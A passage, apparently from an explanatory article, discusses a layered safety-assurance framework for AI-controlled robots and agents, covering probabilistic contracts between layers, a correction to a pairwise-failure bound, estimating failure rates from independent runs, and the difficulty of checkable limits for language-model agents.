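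- **The operational layer** checks whether present conditions are within the robot's operational design domain. If room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, it blocks that part of the plan, and it sets a lower speed for a dim corridor.
- **The functional layer** controls movement as it happens, using mechanisms such as control barrier functions. It stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

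Each layer comes with a contract, which gives a probability that its guarantee holds if its assumptions do. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumptions of the next. If $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold, the probability that all three hold is at least

$$p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

If each of the three layers has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is at least 97%, whether or not their failures are independent. If developers can measure each layer's success rate in the runs where the earlier layers succeeded, they can multiply the three rates to get the exact probability.

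Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula meant to improve the lower limit by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. The formula is wrong as a lower limit because it adds back the probability that all three layers fail too many times. If the layers always fail together, in 1% of runs, the formula gives a 100% probability of safety, when the true figure is 99%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid limit, which in this case is 99%. The mistake matters most when one language model underlies several layers, since a single fault could then affect them all.

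A second, redundant runway detector helps only if it fails on different approaches from the first. In the layered design, by contrast, every guarantee has to hold, so for given failure rates, more runs are completely safe when failures coincide. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that assuming independence makes the calculated limit too pessimistic when failures tend to coincide. The limit still holds, but it may be too loose to show that a system is safe enough even when it is.

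Estimating the probabilities is one of the open problems they list. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, and the same instruction can produce different plans, so they think the usual assumption of independent trials is untenable. But developers can often get independent trials by counting a whole run as one trial. If they start each run afresh with a frozen model and a randomly chosen task, the runs are independent even though the steps within them are not. About 3,000 complete runs without a failure would then support an upper limit of 0.001 on the probability of failure per run for that mix of tasks. This argument would not hold for an agent that carries memories from one run to the next.

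The design also needs limits that a machine can check. A robot's functional layer can use distance, speed and force, but an agent that sends emails or edits code has no equivalent of a braking distance. Permissions and restricted tools can limit what the agent can access or change, but the user layer still has to judge whether a permitted email is deceptive. If that layer uses a language model, developers need a bound on its errors too, including errors on messages written to mislead it.

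Changes in the model or its surroundings raise the same problem as before. If developers replace the language model, they can keep the contracts but must estimate the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts under which a small departure from the assumptions causes only a small loss of assurance. This requires a way to measure how far apart two plans are in meaning. Engineers can measure a 10-centimetre error in a robot's position, but nobody yet has a reliable measure of the difference in meaning between plans such as "archive the files" and "delete the files", which differ by only one word.
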